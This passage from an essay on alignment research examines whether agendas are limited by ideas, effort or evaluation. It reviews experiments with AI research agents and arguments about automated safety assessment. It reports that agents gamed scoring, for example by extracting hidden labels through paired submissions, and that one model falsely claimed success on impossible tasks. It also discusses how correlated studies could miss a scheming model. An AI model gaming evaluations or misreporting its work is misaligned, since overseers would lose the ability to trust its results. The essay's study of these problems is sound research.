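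Christiano, who founded a group devoted to alignment theory, gave even odds that no big theoretical insights are coming. The Google DeepMind team criticised a method it had spent years developing. Neither statement served the interests of the people who made it, so they were probably responding to evidence, though people can also gain attention by renouncing their earlier work.

The number of people who agree matters less if their views share an origin. If twenty theorists like the one above had reached their views independently, their agreement would raise the probability that they are right from 50 to about 97 percent. If they all joined the same group because they already held that view, their agreement might add little to the first theorist's opinion.

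Given Li's results, it would be a mistake for a funder to ignore everyone with a stake in an agenda, because they are often the people who know most about it. It would be better to ask them what has been tried and why it failed, and to ask people from other agendas whether to fund it.

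## Measuring what added effort and added ideas each buy

Researchers' opinions about what limits an agenda depend partly on their training and jobs. A more reliable test would be to add effort or ideas to an agenda and measure how much faster it progresses. This used to be impractical because nobody could hire fifty alignment researchers for a week and then repeat the same work without them. AI agents have made such experiments affordable, and several groups published early versions in 2026.

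### What a measurement needs

To run the counterfactual test as an experiment, researchers have to change one input, hold the others fixed, and use a measure of progress that people working on the agenda accept. Finding such a measure is often the hardest part. For example, an experiment scored on failure rates could not persuade a theorist who wants a worst-case guarantee.

Headcount is easy to measure, but it is an input, not a measure of progress. Comparing it with progress over several years doesn't help much, because other inputs change too. Someone who started interpretability research in 2025 had much more capable models to study than someone who started in 2020, so faster progress would not show how much the extra people contributed. Slower progress would be just as hard to interpret if senior researchers were spending their time training newcomers.

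Paper counts measure output, but they give every paper equal weight. Most entries in ARC's ELK contest were variations on a few approaches, so counting proposals would have greatly overstated the number of ideas. One paper showing that a popular method can't work may be worth more than fifty that slightly improve it.

### Progress per researcher

Economists have a more careful method. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the rate of progress by the number of researchers it took:

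$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\Delta A / A}{S}$$

Here $A$ is whatever the researchers are improving, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $\Delta A/A$ is its yearly growth rate. $S$ is the "effective" number of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A less talented researcher who earns half that wage therefore counts as half a researcher.

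The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of around 35 percent a year. But Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining that growth came to require 18 times as many effective researchers, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. They found similar declines in research on crop yields and on cancer and heart disease.

The result depends on the unit of progress. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that an idea might add a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so by this measure research productivity in the same data rose by a factor of 64,197. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their unit is a convenient definition.

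Alignment researchers would face the same choice. Suppose one year of work cuts a model's rate of deception from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a second year cuts it to 0.1 percent. The second year's reduction is a tenth as large as the first's in percentage points, but both years cut the rate by a factor of 10.

Even with an agreed unit, research productivity is an average, while what limits progress depends on marginal returns. Suppose people duplicate one another's work, so progress is ten times the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred researchers then make 100 units of progress, or one each. Four hundred make 200 units, or half a unit each, but one more researcher would add only about a quarter of a unit. Productivity has halved even though ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume this kind of duplication doesn't happen, but say productivity would still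 be falling even after an extreme correction for it.

The method also converts all spending into researchers, so a fall in a group's productivity would not show which input the group lacked. If researchers earn $150,000 a year, an alignment group that spends $3 million a year counts as 20 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on people or on processors.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

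An experiment can avoid some of these problems by choosing a small task with a clear score. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's often mistaken labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

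Here $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its accuracy when the weak model is the only supervisor. For example, if $w$ is 60 percent and $c$ is 80 percent, $s$ is 64.6 percent at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4 percent at a PGR of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues had two small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. They could invent methods, run experiments, share findings and code, and submit any number of predictions for scoring. After five days, 800 agent-hours, and about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

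Some of the agents' methods recombined older ideas. One that scored 0.93 helped decide which of the weak model's labels to trust by using contrast-consistent search, a probe that Burns and colleagues had developed to find latent knowledge.

The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a method, but only one, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and they suspect that they set up the trial poorly. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according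 to the detailed report, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the small models.

The agents were very good at this problem, but the study is not a clean comparison of human and AI labour. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could also make unlimited submissions, so they were partly choosing methods by their test scores, which inflates the best result. People had already done much of the work by choosing the problem, building the datasets and deciding how to score the results.

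The amounts of labour differed too, though the costs may have been similar. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues later paid their own researchers, their labour for the week would have cost $16,800, excluding compute. The agents would then have recovered about four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money. That is useful to a funder, but it doesn't show whether the extra progress came from more experiments or from better ideas.

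### Vague directions and specific ideas

A second comparison in the study comes closer to separating effort from ideas. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no suggestion of where to start and gave each of another nine a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents with directions improved much faster and finished higher, but those without still reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline.

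The agents without directions achieved a rise of up to 0.46, compared with the full rise of 0.74 (from 0.23 to 0.97). Taken at face value, about 60 percent of the improvement needed no human suggestions beyond the problem itself. That would be hard to explain if the problem had been idea-limited in the sense that extra labour achieves little. But the agents' labour included thinking of ideas, so the experiment measures the combined effect of their effort and their ideas.

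The vague directions also probably shouldn't count as ideas, since one like "Use interpretability tools" doesn't specify a method. They seem to have helped mainly by getting the agents to try different approaches. Agents without them soon converged on a few, such as having the strong model train on its own predictions. Coordinating the agents would fix that, and it takes much less effort than a conceptual advance.

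In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when given specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance than when given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute they could have redirected after early bad results.

### Adding human ideas

Those specific ideas came from a model, so we can learn little from them about what an experienced person could add. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested human ideas on a wider range of problems. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods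 to improve a small open model, each limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU.

On each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured the share $c_b$ of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over $n$ benchmarks, usually three to five:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

Scoring by the geometric mean rewards methods that improve every benchmark. Closing 80, 80 and 5 percent of three gaps gives a score of about 32 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 55 percent. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

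For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The comparison is better evidence of the value of testing and revising ideas than of who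 has better ideas.

The more informative test added human ideas to the agents' work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it, and 30 runs without one. The two groups performed about equally well. On jailbreaks, the researchers also compared seven five-agent teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more varied methods, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the difference could be due to chance.

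An extra idea helps only if the agents wouldn't have found it themselves, which may explain why extra ideas appeared to add nothing. All the agents in the main comparison had a survey of the published literature, and the human ideas also drew on published work. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the same core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it would without pressure. Chen and colleagues say that the test shows only whether it matters who chooses the starting direction, not whether human ideas help. An unpublished idea that opened a new approach could still be very valuable.

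The jailbreak result also makes the benefit of the vague directions less certain. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine in each condition, so part of the difference could be luck. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition in their own set-up, the results varied by more than the differences they saw after removing one of the agents' tools. The two studies don't contradict each other, because broad directions may keep agents from duplicating work while specific ideas may add little on problems with a large published literature.

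Some agents in both studies tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

### Where extra effort stopped helping

Chen and colleagues also ran longer searches, which roughly show how much additional effort improves results. In one, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in a model with 72 billion parameters. Their best score out of 100 was about 4 after two hours, 20 after a day and 39 with 80 hours left. They submitted another 112 models in those 80 hours without improving on that score. Twelve rejected models scored higher, but all of them refused too many harmless requests.

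By then, the agents needed a way to make the model safer without making it less helpful. A lack of ideas may have become the limit, or another week might have produced a suitable method. In a similar run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents were still finding improvements on the last day.

The return to effort also depends on which measure of progress one accepts. For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different places on the leaderboard with an audit, in which an AI system holds adversarial conversations with the model. On prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the best method improved the audit score by 6.6 points over the untrained model, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved it by 6.2. Someone who cares about the benchmarks would conclude that later work was still producing gains, while someone who cares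 about the audit would conclude that it had almost stopped doing so. With so few methods, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the gains really levelled off.

The researchers also list more general limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked only a few general abilities, so the methods may have damaged others. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas than the 28 participants. The results may not apply to open-ended problems.

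### Agents on open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that kind of problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked an author of each paper to grade the result like a conference submission. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its earlier data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate GPU budget.

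The agents completed the engineering without human help on the research itself, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. A paper count would include the two new papers they produced, but human graders clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

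More effort would probably not have fixed the two agents' papers. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer kept rejecting the agents' drafts, and they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws.

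The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents later discarded promising hypotheses after small tests and failed to think of a better experiment. This looks like a shortage of judgement, or what the MATS Research interviews call research taste, although the study's authors disagree about the cause. Neither "idea-limited" nor "effort-limited" describes the problem very well.

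Two papers are a very small sample, and only the one on personas is close to alignment. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge could have influenced the design. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. That agent used up its model budget in just over two days. This partly explains why its experiments were too small, so effort may have been a limit in that case.

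The results still contrast sharply with those of the other two studies. The same model could find effective training methods when it received a score within an hour or so showing whether a method worked, but it couldn't produce a good paper when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Extra agent-hours seem to help a lot with the first kind of problem and little with the second, which is one reason some researchers expect evaluation to become the constraint.

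### A better test

Some of these comparisons changed only the ideas or directions that the agents received, but none changed labour and compute separately. When Chen and colleagues' agents proposed more methods, they also used more GPU time, so labour and compute rose together. A better test would take one agenda and separately vary the number of agents, the team's total compute and the supplied ideas. Each would have a low and a high level, giving eight combinations, and total compute would stay the same when only the number of agents changed.

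The supplied ideas should be ones the agents are unlikely to find themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' use of unpublished papers suggests a source. Researchers with an unpublished method could give its central idea to half the teams and give the other half an equally long description of a published method, so that any difference in results came from the new idea and not from having a starting point.

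Another group of agents should only tune methods that people give them. If Wen and colleagues had restricted nine agents to the four methods that the two researchers tuned, they could have measured how much of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 came from tuning alone. The remainder would have been a rough estimate of how much the agents' own ideas contributed.

The experimenters should score the final methods once, on problems the agents have never seen, because a method may not work beyond the benchmark it was developed on. When Chen and colleagues let a team work on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap there but only 2 percent on a second benchmark, and it worsened results on a third.

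The test would be most persuasive on an agenda whose theorists accept a numerical score. ARC's work on estimating the average output of neural networks is a good candidate, because the matching sampling principle sets a numerical target. Agents could develop estimators on some types of network, and the experimenters could score those estimators on deeper networks or on types nobody had tried. A theorist who doubts that extra labour would help could say in advance what result would change her mind.

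Suppose the scores, averaged over the two levels of compute, came out as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Standard idea | New idea |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 20 | 30 |
| Ten agents | 24 | 50 |

Doubling the number of agents adds 4 points with the standard idea and 20 with the new one. Someone who tested only extra agents would conclude that effort hardly matters. Testing only the new idea would miss two-thirds of the combined gain. If the extra agents cost $10,000 and the new idea costs $50,000, each $1,000 buys 0.4 points from agents alone, 0.2 from the idea alone and 0.5 from both, so a funder with $10,000 should buy the agents and one with $60,000 should buy both.

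Measuring this would take many runs. If scores vary between identical teams with a standard deviation of 6 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points requires about six teams for each of the eight combinations, or 48 in total. Detecting an interaction of 5 points, meaning that extra agents add 5 points more with the new idea than without it, requires about four times as many. At $4 an hour per agent, a team of five agents working for 48 hours costs $960 in model usage, so 48 teams would cost about $46,000, not counting compute. If each team cost as much as the one that reached 0.97, the total would be about $860,000.

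The price of an idea is harder to establish because it includes failed attempts. If a funder pays for ten proposals at $10,000 each and two help, each useful idea has cost $50,000. The test also covers only ideas that improve a score people already accept. ARC's matching sampling principle was valuable largely because it gave researchers a new target, and an experiment designed in 2022 around the existing target could have failed to measure that value.

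## The case that evaluation or institutions are the real constraint

AI agents made fast progress when they had a score for whether a method worked, and did badly when they had to judge their own results. This suggests that research needs a third input besides ideas and effort, the ability to tell good work from bad. Some researchers think alignment mainly lacks this ability, or the institutions that would provide it.

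More labour produces more safety methods that work, but it doesn't help anyone work out which ones they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents propose 100 methods, of which 10 work. Reviewers accept 80 percent of the methods that work and 20 percent of those that don't, so they accept 8 that work and 18 that don't. Only 31 percent of the accepted methods work. With ten times as many agents, reviewers accept 80 that work and 180 that don't, which is the same share. If they instead accepted only 2 percent of the methods that don't work, the share would rise to 82 percent.

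### When research becomes cheap to produce

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations. In their experiments, agents exploited the scoring. On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could label solutions without learning anything from the weak teacher. They also extracted hidden labels by submitting their predictions twice, with one answer changed, and checking which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

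The same study also contains evidence that evaluation is fairly easy. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' methods, and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an earlier essay, claims that evaluating alignment research is a lot easier than generating it, and therefore proposes automating most of the generation so that people can concentrate on evaluation.

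Evaluation can be much easier than generation and still become the constraint. By Amdahl's law, the faster agents produce research, the larger the share of total time spent checking it. *Automation collapse* makes the more pessimistic argument that if people validate automated alignment research by testing it, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, and this will take a similar amount of work to assuring a human-written method.

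### The argument from undetected errors

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most detailed version of the worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to help align the next. Before each release, people and agents combine their research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

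1. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable AI directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did.
2. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply.
3. People are systematically wrong about some of these judgements.
4. Errors in different studies are correlated, so a large body of evidence can be much weaker than it looks.
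5. A company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

The third premise depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about the result is systematically flawed. This is probably true of deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one.

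Tasks with a clear measure of success often include decisions that are hard to evaluate. An agent that attacks a model to find weaknesses can count its successful attacks, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did.

Scientists have made long-lasting errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But experiments helped correct this mistake, and in most fields researchers can be wrong for a while without serious consequences, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise.

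*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the same point by comparing alignment research with capabilities research. Researchers who try to make a model more capable can usually find out whether they succeeded, and the feedback is not dangerous. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then update the model. A core crux, according to the post, is whether any alignment tasks have reasonably safe and direct feedback. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, as Barak does, will think small failures provide much of this feedback.

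Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model would know it was being tested. They can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. The evidence from current models is less worrying. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples, but anyone who ran the code would have found out. The argument concerns future errors that are harder to check, and this rate can't establish how common those will be.

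### Ten studies that share an assumption

The fourth premise can cause problems even if researchers honestly report the uncertainty in every study. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of AI behaviour, for example that training selects one of many characters the model has learned to play.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before any studies there is a 50 percent chance that the model is scheming. If it isn't scheming, a study always gives a reassuring result. If it is, a study detects this half the time when its main assumption is true, but never when the assumption is false. The assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false. All ten studies give reassuring results.

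An analyst who thinks that each study relies on its own assumption would calculate the chance that ten studies in a row miss a scheming model as

$$(0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

If all ten rely on the same assumption, the chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

If $q$ is the chance of missing a scheming model, the probability that the model is scheming after all the reassuring results is $q/(1+q)$:

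| Reassuring studies | Risk if each has its own assumption | Risk if all share one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

The two ways of counting give the same result for any single study, but after ten studies their results differ by a factor of 36. If the shared assumption is false, the ten studies contain no information and the risk is still 50 percent.

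The example also shows when evaluation is the binding constraint. Another ten studies would lower the true risk only from 9.2 to 9.1 percent. Testing the assumption well enough to cut the doubt about it from 10 to 1 percent would lower the risk to 1.1 percent. An analyst who treated the studies as independent would see little reason to run that test, because she would already think the risk was a quarter of a percent.

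In practice, nobody has a list of what the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation: agents with the same weights and training, reviewers with the same biases, and methods or concepts common to the whole field. They add that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether each lands heads and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Comparing studies in pairs would therefore miss some correlations.

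Some evidence already suggests that AI agents produce similar work. Anthropic reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The comparison is imperfect because these were proposed fixes, not safety assessments. But if the technique had a hidden flaw, nearly all the proposals would have it too.

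One reader of the Bowkis paper compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008. Analysts used data from years in which house prices had only risen to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. Someone had to question the choice of years to find the error, because better calculations on the same data wouldn't have revealed it.

Another reader doubted that AI research would create much false confidence. People will know that some of it is bad, even if they can't tell which parts, so they will give all of it less weight. Companies might have millions of AI-written papers but learn only as much from them as from thousands of human ones. This seems plausible for careful readers, although a company under pressure to release a model may trust the research too much and deploy something dangerous. If companies are properly sceptical, evaluation is more clearly a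 constraint on progress, because they will get little benefit from their agents until they find a better way to check the agents' work.

### Using easy research to help with hard research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful because he thinks much of the field is no harder to evaluate than ordinary science. He divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind is "number go up", where people only check whether a score improved. "Normal science" also requires interpreting experiments, but new data or mathematical proof can correct mistaken judgments. In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where disagreements often persist.

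This classification doesn't depend on how much creativity the research took. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He does count the original ELK report and the first debate paper, since nobody could properly test either proposal when it appeared. The discovery of emergent misalignment counts as empirical research.

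He would automate empirical alignment research first. It should be easier to automate because experiments provide feedback and run at the speed of computers, and companies could then use the automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

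Evaluators can also look at how someone produced a piece of work. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to invent it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, researchers who can't judge an AI's conclusions might study how its behaviour changes between easy problems and harder ones they can still check, to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check.

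The main difficulty with this plan, which Bowkis and colleagues identify, is that a method that works on string theory might not work on alignment, and researchers can't measure how well it carries over unless they can already evaluate alignment work. Empirical research isn't always easy to judge either, since someone has to decide what a result on a proxy implies. Carlsmith's plan could still improve that judgement. He is only cautiously optimistic that it would be enough, and he treats shortages of time, compute, staff or data as separate ways to fail.

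One commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith's three categories were a distraction, and that he should have focused on how easy progress is to verify. In the commenter's view, some biologists work out the truth early from indirect evidence, then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in their institutions and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith was happy to make ease of verification the basic distinction, but wanted to explain where it comes from. He thought that experiments and formal methods were among the main sources.

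This reply is more useful than the original categories for deciding what limits an agenda, because it allows for experiments that are hard to interpret and theories that are easy to check. For example, a proof about debate may be easier to verify than a claim about what a sparse autoencoder has found in a language model.

A second commenter gave an example from biology. He had found two very different figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both measurements were repeatable, so repeating them wouldn't have explained the difference. He thought the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two nerve cells. Carlsmith replied that scientists could probably test this explanation once someone had suggested it. The commenter agreed that people can usually check an objection that an AI raises, but said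 they can't easily verify an AI's claim that a paper has no conceptual errors.

### Institutions as the constraint

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research. The field mostly lacks institutional capacity, it argues, so useful progress depends on building institutions. The paper criticises the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research, which assumes that progress is limited by how capable AI systems are and will therefore speed up as those systems become more dangerous. From this assumption, some researchers and forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

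By the counterfactual test, this view implies that money spent on institutions would speed up alignment more than money spent on more capable AI researchers. The experiments with agents don't support this for every kind of problem. The agents in Wen et al. and Chen et al. beat human baselines on measurable tasks without any new institutions. Those in Kirgis et al. failed on open-ended questions partly because of poor judgement, which a better model might fix.

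Institutions probably matter more once the research is done. Someone has to check it independently, and someone has to be able to delay a release if the results are bad. A more capable model could help with the checking, but it can't give reviewers access to a company's systems or make executives listen to them. Several companies may also learn to automate research at about the same time, and then it wouldn't be enough for one of them to prioritize alignment.

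The claim is most convincing about timing. If it takes two years to train a good reviewer, nobody who starts training when a 12-month critical period begins will be ready before it ends. AI labour might do a year's worth of experiments in a week, but it is much less likely to speed up hiring, legislation or agreements between rival companies as much. So even if capability is the main constraint today, institutions could become the constraint during the critical period, and people would have to build them beforehand.

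A company could require human approval for every step and still have almost no human evaluation. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque AI system labels the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that the judge would often overrule the system, and thinks people would find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing that its successor is safe.

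Conitzer also calls fully automating alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over is itself alignment research, the last that people do. They have to evaluate at least that system themselves, and he doubts they could do it well without a clearer picture of what might go wrong.

### Is evaluation an idea, effort or a separate input?

Evaluation is limited by effort when reviewers know how to find errors but don't have time. Companies can address this by hiring more reviewers or using agents to replicate results. If each reviewer independently catches half of all errors, five reviewers will miss only 3 percent of them. But if a bias shared by all the reviewers hides a fifth of the errors, five reviewers would miss about 22 percent, and fifty would still miss 20 percent.

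To catch the rest, someone has to think of a new way of checking. ARC's matching sampling principle, for example, gave researchers a standard for judging estimates. In such cases, an agenda limited by evaluation is idea-limited, because it lacks ideas for better measures, and the remedy is to fund people who might invent them. ELK and debate are attempts to improve evaluation, so a breakthrough on either could help researchers on many other agendas.

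Evaluation is a separate input when people have good tests and enough reviewers but nobody trusts or acts on the results. The reviewers might depend on the company for their jobs, or lack the power to delay a release. Solving this requires changing who does the reviewing and what happens after they find a problem, since neither better tests nor more hours of review would solve it.

An experiment could help distinguish these cases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team should have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers could vary both the number of reviewers and the method of review. The constraint would be effort if extra reviewers found many more errors, and ideas if only a new method helped. The organisers could then give the findings to the people who approve releases and see whether a serious error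 changed the decision. The main weakness is that the organisers can plant only errors they have thought of, and the most worrying errors are the ones nobody expects.

Whether evaluation is the main constraint probably depends on the agenda. ARC had little trouble rejecting ELK proposals, so better evaluation would not have helped much at that stage. Recognising a solution would have been harder, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. In sparse autoencoder research, the lack of a good measure of progress became a problem much earlier, and a better test in 2023 might have saved more work than another thousand processors.
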